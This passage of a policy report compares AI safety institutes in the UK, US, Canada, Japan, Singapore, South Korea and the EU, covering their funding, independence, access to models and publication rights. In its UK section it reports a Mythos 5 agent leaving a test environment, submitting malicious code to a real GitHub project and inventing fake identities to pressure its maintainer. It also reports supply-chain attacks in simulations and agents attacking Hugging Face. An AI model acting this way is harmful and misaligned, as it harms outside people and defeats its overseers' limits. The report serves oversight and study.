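| £66 million | Annual budget | One year |
| £240 million | Allocation made in 2025 | Not stated, but probably three or four years |
| £360 million | Total government backing as of May 2026 | From 2023 into future years |
| £120 million | Additional money announced in October 2026 | Not stated |

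All of this money is public, so the institute does not need fees or donations from the companies it tests. This protection depends on political support, since a later chancellor could cut the budget without changing any law.

The institute had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service, but many had turned down pay packages worth millions at AI companies. Some called the job a "tour of duty", which implies returning to industry afterwards, with the usual risk to independence, although people who mainly wanted money would probably not have joined.

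### The renaming of February 2025

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the minister in charge of DSIT, told a security conference in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute would also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office and work with the defence ministry's science laboratory.

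Kyle explained the exclusion in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, saying that the institute's staff were scientists and should not be "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". The argument has some force, because people disagree about what fair treatment is, and a technical body that takes a side can lose the trust of half the legislature. The US Office of Technology Assessment avoided controversy for the same reason. But much of the work on bias is ordinary measurement, such as checking whether a model rejects equally qualified applicants at different rates. Staff could publish those rates and let politicians decide which differences are unacceptable.

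The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected to the new ties with defence. It saw them as a sign that the government was shifting its focus to using advanced AI in defence and national security, and warned that the models' cyber weaknesses made this risky. A tester that works closely with the military may come under pressure to approve the tools the military wants.

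#### Did the work stay the same?

Kyle claimed that the institute's work "won't change". This was not strictly true even at the time, because he announced a new team in the same press release. Hogarth claimed, more cautiously, that the institute had focused on security from the start.

The institute's later publications mostly support them. It kept testing whether models could help with cyber-attacks and with chemical and biological weapons. In the spring of 2026 it reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had become much quicker at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which takes a skilled human about 20 hours. It also kept working on subjects that the word "security" might seem to leave out, such as whether models detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. In 2025 it published a study finding that chatbots can shift people's political opinions, a sensitive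 subject for a body that had just promised to stay away from freedom of speech.

The risk of people losing control of AI also stayed on the agenda. Kyle mentioned it in Munich, and ten days later he wrote to Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The institute's 2026 reports on disobedient AI agents dealt with this risk.

The institute also seems to have kept bias out of its work. In October 2025 Lloyd listed its subjects as cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. A list of publications cannot show how much work on bias the institute would otherwise have done, and other parts of government may study it. The omission matters more now that public services use AI, because a model that treated benefit claimants unfairly would embarrass British ministers, while most of the institute's findings reflect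 badly on American companies.

#### The agreement with Anthropic

Kyle used the same press release to announce an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and scientific research. The government's Sovereign AI unit, not the institute, had negotiated it. But DSIT housed both bodies, and in a single statement Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he hoped the company's assistant Claude could help British government agencies and promised to keep working with the institute on evaluating AI.

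The department was therefore seeking a partnership with Anthropic while its own staff looked for faults in the company's products. This does not mean anyone softened a result, and the institute later published some of its harshest findings about an Anthropic model. The risk is that a minister who wants the partnership to succeed will see a bad test result as a diplomatic problem.

### What the voluntary agreements allow

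The companies give the institute access to many of their models before release. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have had both of Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, before release. The institute can also get more access than customers do. In one test of Mythos 5 that summer, its staff worked with the safeguards of Anthropic's general-release models switched off, which shows what a model can do if someone gets past them.

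When the institute's staff find a problem, they tell the developer. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, told the New York Times that companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". His team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips from it. Companies probably take part mainly because they get free expert testing.

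The institute does not receive information about how companies train their models. Its staff can observe that a model misbehaves, but have to rely on the developer to find out why. They also cannot delay a release or order a repair.

#### Who decides what comes out

The institute publishes much of its research but shares a lot of it only with certain government agencies and companies. No statute gives it a right to publish. Since it is part of a government department, ministers could presumably block a report, although no one has documented a case.

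Ministers have also declined to disclose which models the institute has tested. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether it had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had to Google's Gemini 3. Narayan (2026) answered in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government did not give "a running commentary" on such matters. When another member asked about xAI's Grok in March, Narayan (2026) repeated the phrase and cited "commercial and security sensitivities".

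The government has not applied this rule consistently. In May a minister told the Commons that the institute had worked with all the leading companies before they released their models, according to Westminster Brief. Ministers named Mythos and Fable in June, and the Cabinet Office named OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. The government seems willing to talk about access when the news is good. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether silence about a model means the institute is testing it, has never received it, or has found something bad. A dated list of tested models, without results, would help in Britain for the same reason as in the United States.

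### The dispute of autumn 2026

The Commons science committee warned in July 2026 that Britain could lose access to foreign technology. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* reports the committee's concern that having enough computing power in Britain would not guarantee access to the best models. The institute lost access to one of these models within two months of the warning.

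Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only on 1 September, without first giving it to the institute for testing, although American testers had received it. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times, this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. British officials told the newspaper that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

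Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote in a letter to Byrne that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added, in the letter as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, that the institute was in daily contact with its industry partners and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. A parliamentary committee thus obtained the kind of answer that Narayan had refused to give in January and March.

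De Zoete's explanation makes the decision look less like a snub, since Anthropic had excluded every foreign organisation. But it does not make clear whether the company or the US government made the decision, or what had changed since Mythos 5. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Mythos 5 had also been limited to selected American organisations after a US government review, and the institute had still been able to test it.

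#### The White House's request

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with the UK institute until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, then led by Sean Cairncross, one of the officials who had told the US institute in June to stop publishing. Neither company answered ITPro's request for confirmation.

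A senior US official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with the institute's early access to Astra only weeks before, unless American testers had already finished with the model. If they had, the policy requires American testing to come first but does not bar British testing altogether.

Testing models after the Americans could still make the institute's work much less useful. The new models were already on sale when the reports appeared, so a British test that began after the American review might have come too late to count as pre-deployment testing. The institute's staff can always examine the version that customers use, but they lose the chance to warn a developer before release and may also lose access to the version with fewer safeguards.

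#### The October announcement

In October Narayan announced that the institute's scientists were "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". The Indian Express noted that he did not name all the models. The one he named belongs to Google, so his announcement does not establish that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies in Politico's report, had handed over the models they released in September.

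When a reporter asked about access, Narayan said that conversations with the Americans had made him very confident that the institute "will be able to test" the latest models. He added that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access more widely, but Narayan came close to admitting that it could.

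The dispute shows a form of industry dependence that the older assessment bodies did not face. A company may be willing to lend the institute its model but withhold it at its own government's request. The institute could not solve this by wording its reports carefully, because the objection is not about the reports.

A British law might not solve the problem either. Parliament could require developers to submit a model for testing before they sell it in Britain, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal would allow. This would give the government some leverage over a widely sold model such as Opus 5.5, but much less over Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to approved partners. A company facing contradictory demands from the British and American governments would also probably obey the American one. A binding agreement between the two governments, with a deadline for passing models on,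 may be more promising. The British and American institutes already have a memorandum on sharing research and testing, but it did not prevent the dispute.

### Advisers, intelligence officers and model credits

Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute, to avoid a conflict of interest. Investors valued the company at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and were discussing a valuation of $900 billion by May 2026, so selling probably cost him a lot of money. The sale is good evidence of his seriousness, and it removed the most obvious conflict.

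Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, also advised Keir Starmer on AI while he was prime minister. Transformer still described her as holding both roles in July 2026 and cited such links as a reason the institute has more influence than its American counterpart. She could explain a worrying test result directly to the prime minister, whereas the head of the US institute had little part in the June decisions about Anthropic. But an adviser helps make policy and shares responsibility for it. If the institute's tests later suggested that the policy was wrong, Leung would be reviewing her own advice.

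Adam Beaumont, who became interim director in September 2025, had been a senior AI official at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. GCHQ deals with real hackers every day, so experience there is useful for judging whether a model would help them, but it may also make secrecy feel normal. De Zoete had replaced Beaumont by September 2026.

People also move from government to the companies. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public body that funds ambitious research. In September 2026 Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what assessment the government had made before allowing it (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford's posts are outside the institute, but its staff can see that advising the government on AI may lead to a job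 with a developer.

#### Credits for the biosecurity laboratory

The October 2026 package that gave the institute its extra £120 million also included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give the lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, which at face value could be twice the government's contribution.

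Such credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and the lab can spend them only on the companies' own products. Once its scientists have built their methods around those models, switching will be expensive. Narayan said in the same announcement that Britain could not afford "to rely entirely on technology built overseas", but the lab will depend partly on free access to American models.

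The lab is separate from the institute, and Eastern Eye reports that details of its remit have yet to emerge. Nothing suggests that the credits depend on what the institute publishes. But ministers now have something to lose by offending either company. A minister deciding whether to release a damaging report on an OpenAI model might think of the lab, even if OpenAI never mentioned it. The government could reduce this risk by publishing the terms of the credits, especially the conditions under which a company may withdraw them.

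### Findings the companies would not have chosen

The best evidence of the institute's independence is that it has found serious gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, and has published some of the details under its own name. But some of its alarming reports were not unwelcome to developers. In April 2026 the UK government told business leaders that the institute had found Anthropic's Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. This supported Anthropic's own account, since the company had already declared the model too dangerous for general release.

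The incident report on Mythos 5 is a better test. In the summer of 2026 the institute was running cyber evaluations in which AI agents had to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. It reviewed 122 runs, of which 43 involved Mythos 5 and 35 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 separate actions outside the limits of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. This implies that Mythos 5 broke the limits in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

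These rates need some caution because, as the institute explained, the 19 actions were not separate incidents, and most came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent between 25 and 28 July. After failing to get into the simulated network, the agent submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that it also invented fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

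The report embarrassed the institute as well as Anthropic, because the institute's own test setup had let an agent reach the outside world. The institute published the numbers, though it could have passed the finding to Anthropic privately. According to its website, on 1 October it described changes to its security and the work that remained.

The institute and Anthropic published a joint review of the incident on 23 October. The review was less independent than one by an outsider, since both organisations had mistakes to explain, but it was still critical. The institute found that Mythos 5 continued its attack after being told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. When Anthropic replayed the situation from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

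Because the institute lost access in September, it could not check before the release of Mythos 5.1 how far Anthropic had fixed the problem the institute had exposed in Mythos 5. Anthropic reported that the newer model took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, but cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour.

There is little sign that the dispute made the institute more timid. On 28 September, six days after the releases that the White House had reportedly asked the companies to withhold, the institute published a finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains (the shared code that other programs rely on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It published this even though OpenAI had given it early access to the model.

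#### The letter to Burnham

On 29 November the institute's two directors wrote to Burnham about the risks of AI systems that build their successors. They posted the letter on the institute's site the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that "no reliable evidence" shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

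These statements are uncomfortable for the companies, but Burnham wanted the public to hear them. 10 Downing Street said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that he had asked the institute to publish the letter. He quoted it to a parliamentary committee in support of an international agreement on AI that he hopes to reach in 2027, when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies. The institute is also to draft proposed international standards for those talks.

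The letter therefore shows that the institute will criticise the industry when the prime minister agrees. The institute has yet to publish a major finding that a British government wanted to suppress, such as evidence that an AI system in public services was unsafe or that a minister had exaggerated what the institute could test. The US institute was also useful to its government until its reports became inconvenient, and the British one has no legal right to publish if the same happens to it.

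## Institutes in Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union

In spring 2026 the UK institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos model, although no law gave it the right to do so. The European Union had an AI law and an AI Office to enforce it, but the European Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access to the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. In August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand information from developers and fine them.

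Four countries placed their institutes inside existing organisations. Canada chose an industry ministry, Japan a public technology agency, Singapore a university centre and South Korea a state laboratory. These hosts also have other work, most of which involves promoting AI.

### Canada: an industry ministry and a research charity

Canada's innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) in November 2024. The US institute adopted the same abbreviation in June 2025. The Canadian institute has a budget of C$50 million over five years and is part of the federal industry ministry, where a dedicated office oversees the research agenda (Government of Canada, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2024).

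Canada's institute exists by ministerial decision. The government presented it as part of a strategy that also included a proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but that bill stalled when then-Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament in January 2025. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* reports that Evan Solomon, who became AI minister that May, does not plan to revive the bill.

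Unusually, the ministry gave slightly more than half of the Canadian AI Safety Institute's funding, C$27 million, to CIFAR, a research charity that steers its own part of the programme (Brooks, 2024, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*). A council of experts guides that part, with members from CIFAR, the government's National Research Council and three AI research institutes, and a few seats for others. The National Research Council runs the second part, on subjects the government chooses.

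A minister who disliked a study funded through CIFAR could not order the researchers to change it, but the ministry could decline to renew the agreement that pays for it. CIFAR's researchers have also studied subjects that an institute focused on security might avoid. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, one project tries to reduce AI models' bias against speakers of minority dialects. The UK institute had given up work on bias earlier that year.

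The government-directed half of the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute is more likely to upset a company than the arm's-length half. The institute lists joint testing with foreign institutes, and advice to developers and the public about dangerous systems, under its government-directed projects. CIFAR, which runs the arm's-length half, mostly pays for academic research. If a test found a serious fault in a popular model, the people who wrote it up would probably be working in the government-directed half.

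#### The OpenAI review

When the institute launched, officials had not decided whether to ask for models before their release, a senior official told The Logic. A minister's intervention led to the institute's best-known examination of a company. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had earlier banned the shooter from ChatGPT over worrying conversations but had not told the police.

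Solomon met OpenAI's chief executive in March, and the government said he would ask the institute to examine the company's model and advise his office. In April he announced that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report. CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026) quotes his promise that "we will get accountability".

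OpenAI had strong reasons to cooperate without a legal order, since Solomon had told the company that all options were on the table. Such access lasts only while the minister remains interested. Solomon also chose the subject, announced the access and promised accountability before the staff had finished their work, so a report that found OpenAI's procedures reasonable would have been awkward for him. The government does not appear to have published the report by early December 2026, so outsiders cannot tell whether the staff felt pressure to avoid that finding.

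Solomon has other aims for AI besides safety. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, from June 2026, sets a target of raising the share of businesses that use AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. It also promises C$50 million to expand the institute and conduct "transparent evaluations of AI models". A month later the institute published its first blog post, on what evaluators should disclose about their tests. The new money and the blog post suggest more public testing, but neither gives the staff a right to publish a result that the minister would rather withhold.

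The institute also has a research agreement with Cohere, a Canadian AI developer that the government has engaged to help modernise its operations. The ministry therefore has an interest in the success of a company whose models its staff may test, much as the British government did when it signed its agreement with Anthropic.

### Japan: a council of ministries

Japan launched its institute in February 2024, nine months before Canada. The economy ministry (METI), the Cabinet Office and the Information-technology Promotion Agency announced it jointly in *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024). The institute was set up inside the agency, with Akiko Murakami as director, and its first job was to study how to evaluate the safety of AI.

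The agency provides the secretariat, but a council of ministries and agencies, set up in the Cabinet Office, deliberates on important matters, according to introductory slides from the Japan AI Safety Institute (2024). A steering committee inside the institute reports to the council. By August 2025, 12 ministries and five public organisations were taking part, including the police, the defence ministry and the ministries for health and agriculture (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025). The council reviewed government policy, and the steering committee, chaired by the institute's director, assessed project plans.

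This arrangement makes it harder for one minister to redirect the institute. Howard Lutnick changed the US institute's mission with a press release. A Japanese economy minister who wanted to drop a subject could face objections from the police or the health ministry on the council. The director's role in assessing projects also gives the technical staff some say over their own work.

However, the ministries on the Japanese council all belong to the same government. The German parliament's rapporteurs come from opposing parties, so at least one of them usually has a reason to object when the government wants a study stopped. Nobody on the Japanese council has that reason if the whole cabinet wants a study stopped.

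Involving many ministries could also make the institute cautious. Each ministry oversees a part of the economy that may benefit from AI, and a project that all of them accept is less likely to embarrass any of them. It is impossible to tell from an organisation chart how often this happens. Four of the five public organisations are research bodies, including the large science institute RIKEN, so the institute at least has a source of expertise outside the companies.

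### Singapore: a university centre with a government title

Singapore's AI safety institute began as a national centre for research on "trust technologies", such as methods for protecting privacy and sharing data securely. The government announced the centre in June 2022. The country's economic development agency, the EDB, reports that the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government body for the digital sector, appointed Nanyang Technological University (NTU) to set it up. Almost two years later, IMDA made this Digital Trust Centre Singapore's AI safety institute, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024).

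The S$50 million often cited for the institute is funding for the whole centre, not the institute's own budget. IMDA and the National Research Foundation provided it from October 2022, before the centre was designated as a safety institute, and it also pays for privacy and other research.

A university is in some ways a good place for this work, because academic researchers expect to publish and their careers depend more on other academics than on a minister. But IMDA awarded the title and could presumably award it to someone else without consulting parliament. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* also describes the centre as leading the country's AI testing "in partnership with" IMDA, so the testers are closer to the government than the university's name suggests.

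Germany's assessment office also works under contract, but for an all-party committee, whereas IMDA co-financed Singapore's Digital Trust Centre partly to help local businesses grow. The centre's stated objectives include helping industry go digital and strengthening Singapore's reputation as a trusted hub. That reputation gives the government a reason to want rigorous tests, since people would not trust a hub whose tests always came out well, but less reason to publicise faults in products from companies it hopes to attract.

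### South Korea: a state laboratory and an article in the law

The South Korean institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state laboratory. Its first director, Kim Myung-joo, said at the opening ceremony that it would support "domestic AI companies in minimizing risk factors that hinder their global competitiveness" (Asia Business Daily, *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub... 'AI Safety Research Institute' Opens*).

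A month later the National Assembly passed a framework law on AI, which took effect in January 2026 and gives the institute the clearest legal basis of the four national institutes. Smart City Korea (2024), a government website, cites Article 12 as the basis for operating the institute, which is to specialise in protecting people's lives, health and property from the dangers of AI.

It is less clear how much protection the article gives. According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the law calls on the science minister to "establish, designate, or operate" a safety institute. This wording ensures that somebody has the task, but it seems to let a minister give it to another organisation, so the present staff could lose their jobs without any breach of the law.

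The law also seems to give the staff too few powers. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, urges the National Assembly to amend Article 12 so that the institute can test AI systems already in use, monitor failures and publish its findings. This suggests that the article does not clearly authorise all of this now. ITIF is not campaigning for strict rules, since the same paper proposes replacing the law's detailed self-assessments with measurable targets and no longer using computing power to decide which models are risky. ITIF wants public test results partly as a substitute for paperwork.

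Kim still headed the institute in July 2026, after a 2025 election had given the presidency to the other main party. This is some evidence that the institute is not tied to one party. But Kim has defined its role so modestly that a new president had little reason to replace him. In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026), he described the institute as "not a regulator but a sherpa" guiding the way to a safe AI era. An institute that depends on the goodwill of those it guides may find it hard to tell them to stop.

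### The European Commission's AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. Because the office regulates developers as well as testing their models, its relationship with them differs from that of all the national institutes.

Before August 2026 the difference was mostly theoretical. That spring OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier welcomed the offer and called such access an ideal outcome for the talks with Anthropic too, but would not say whether the Commission had asked for Mythos. The Commission had not yet decided which of its departments or agencies would receive OpenAI's model.

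#### What the law compels

Since 2 August, the EU's AI Office has been able to request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual sales.

Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the procedure starts with a formal written request, which must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself. In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

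A company that wants to sell its next model in Europe cannot withhold it from the AI Office over a harsh report, though it could do so under the British and American agreements. The office's staff therefore have much less reason to soften a finding. The AI Office also requests information as part of its ordinary work, whereas the US Office of Technology Assessment needed a board vote for each subpoena.

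However, the office's powers of compulsion have a gap before a model's release, when the national institutes most want access. Some legal experts argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who largely agreed, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model got out of its test environment and affected the EU market. On that reading, the office's power begins roughly when the UK institute's pre-deployment testing ends.

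The office also needs a place to run the models. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission was still building its own secure test environments in September and was in contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. The right to evaluate a dangerous model is of limited use until staff can do so without the model escaping from them too. Even practised testers can fail at this, as the UK institute's experience with Mythos 5 showed that summer.

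#### How the Commission has used its powers

The first binding requests went out in late August. One set went to developers of advanced models and covered security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office about complying.

The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents, in which AI agents had broken out of tests and attacked outside organisations. In the best-known incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. On 6 November the office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that she wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

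She said that the companies must report such incidents and had done so, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also reports her view that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Companies that are legally required to answer still cannot provide information they do not have. A tester with hands-on access might have found some of it, which is a reason to think that the office's power to evaluate models will eventually matter more than its power to request information.

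In December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps before the end of the month or in January. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, which relays the report, quotes a spokesman as saying that the Commission had so far sent only requests for information and was assessing the answers. Some earlier headlines had prematurely called those requests an investigation.

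#### A regulator under a commissioner

Virkkunen, who announced most of these steps, is a politician whose portfolio includes "tech sovereignty", the effort to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. A finding against an American developer could help that cause. The Commission also has to manage relations with Washington, where President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. Either consideration could affect when the Commission opens a case or how hard it pushes, even if nobody interferes with a test.

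So far the Commission has been willing to offend Washington. In July it fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. If the investigations slip to January, it may only be because staff are still reading the answers.

The law offers some protection, because a commissioner cannot remove the powers alone; the EU's legislators would have to amend the Act. They did amend it this summer, postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and, for some products, to August 2028, but they kept the AI Office's August start date. The Act also gives the Commission as a whole the power to demand information from model providers. The AI Office exercises that power, but a future Commission could presumably reorganise the office or move its staff without amending the Act.

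A panel of independent scientists provides a partial check on the Commission. Its members include Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers and a prominent voice on the dangers of AI. Punto Informatico reports that the AI Office followed the panel's advice in sending its requests. If the Commission ignored a warning, the panel's members could say so because they have secure jobs elsewhere, though they depend on the Commission for confidential information.

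### The international network

In November 2024, ten governments and institutions launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its founding statement (2024) lists Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The network's members renamed it after a meeting in San Diego a year later. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) dates the announcement to December 2025, when "measurement, evaluation and science" replaced "safety" in the name and Britain became the network's coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the change as a renewed focus on long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name was probably also easier to defend in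 Washington, where the administration had already removed "safety" from its own institute's name. All ten members stayed, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025).

Governments with different policies can cooperate on measurement. Singapore and Britain have led joint tests of how models behave in different languages, and Canada contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. Canada and Australia wrote a shared research agenda on AI-generated content. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes how the members continued work on common guidance for evaluations at a later meeting in Seoul.

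The Canadian institute committed C$1 million, through CIFAR, to a British-led project on keeping AI systems under control. In July 2026 it agreed with its South Korean counterpart to exchange information on risks, testing tools and evaluations.

#### When a member loses access

An institute that loses early access to a model can get tools and advice from the others. With a shared set of tests, its staff could begin testing the public version on the day of release instead of spending weeks preparing. An institute that still has access could share its findings if its agreement with the developer allowed it.

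An institute probably could not pass on a model it had been lent, because developers lend models to particular institutes on particular terms and might not lend another to an institute that shared one without permission. The EU's AI Office does not depend on such permission, but it would have trouble sharing company secrets obtained under legal compulsion, and its powers may begin too late to replace a lost pre-release test.

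The government that reportedly asked for models to be withheld in the autumn 2026 dispute over British access is a member of the network, and the other nine members cannot overrule it. Most of them also depend on the same few American companies, so a policy that shuts out one foreign institute is likely to shut out several.

#### When a member loses political support

If a government silences its institute, foreign institutes can keep some of the work public, as the UK institute did in 2026. They can do this only for models they can access, and it does not help the silenced staff.

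Governments can send money across borders, as the Canadian contribution shows, but a government that wanted to close its own institute would be unlikely to let another government pay to keep it open. Shared projects can also bring in private funders. The British-led project had raised C$29 million from a coalition that included Amazon Web Services, a cloud company with a commercial interest in AI.

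Foreign partners can also protest, but the European technology assessment network's letter did not save the Danish board. An AI institute's partners would find it harder to object, because most of them work for governments that also have to negotiate with the institute's own government about trade and defence.

In Canada, Solomon and Prime Minister Mark Carney have proposed something stronger, a "global technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. On 3 December 2026, days after the Canadian government disclosed an AI-enabled attack on its systems, Solomon called the plan urgent but did not say whether other countries had agreed to it, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). The Financial Stability Board's recommendations are not binding, so a board that closely copied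 it could criticise a government for withholding a model from foreign testers but could not force the government to hand it over.

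## Which safeguards each body has, and how far the comparison holds

Foreign partners can do little for an institute that its own government wants to silence, so most of its protection has to come from its own legal and financial arrangements. The table applies the eight-item checklist to the six bodies that differ most. "Law" means the safeguard is secured in law, "Practice" means it exists only in practice, and "Unclear" marks a few points that the known rules do not settle. The first two columns describe the Office of Technology Assessment and the Danish Board of Technology just before they lost their funding.

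| Safeguard | Office of Technology Assessment | Danish board | TAB (Germany) | US institute | UK institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Statutory footing | Law | Law | Law | Absent | Absent | Law |
| 2. Board with more than one master | Law | Law | Practice | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| 3. Head protected from dismissal | Law | Unclear | Practice | Absent | Practice | Unclear |
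| 4. Secure money from outside the industry | Practice | Practice | Law | Practice | Practice | Practice |
| 5. Say over its own agenda | Law | Law | Absent | Practice | Practice | Law |
| 6. Right to information | Law | Absent | Absent | Practice | Practice | Law |
| 7. Right to publish | Law | Law | Practice | Absent | Practice | Absent |
| 8. Conflict rules and outside review | Practice | Unclear | Practice | Practice | Practice | Practice |

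The entries for the institutes in Canada, Japan and Singapore would be much like those in the UK column, since none of these institutes is established by an act. South Korea's institute is, but the act protects its task better than its staff. The Rathenau Institute and Britain's parliamentary science office are harder to assess because they rely on a strong host, which the checklist doesn't cover. This omission is a weakness, since a respected host may have done more for both bodies than any single item on the checklist.

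### Marks open to dispute

#### Publication

The Office of Technology Assessment gets "Law" for publication even though the elected members of its board could withhold some reports. The U.S. Congress defined the Office as the board and the director together, so the Office itself made that decision.

Giving the US institute "Practice" would be generous. It published reports until June 2026 and may do so again, but a custom that officials have suspended for about half a year offers no protection. Even before the halt, the institute had published only a handful of its assessments. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, it had completed more than 40 by May 2026, including some of unreleased models.

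Freedom of information law has not filled the gap. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for documents about the government's voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. Despite that agreement, the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Those documents concern the framework, not the centre's test results, but an unpublished assessment would probably be at least as hard to obtain.

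The EU's AI Office is rated "Absent" because a commissioner makes its announcements and it does not yet regularly publish its own evaluations. This could change quickly, since it has had its powers for only four months.

#### Protection of the head

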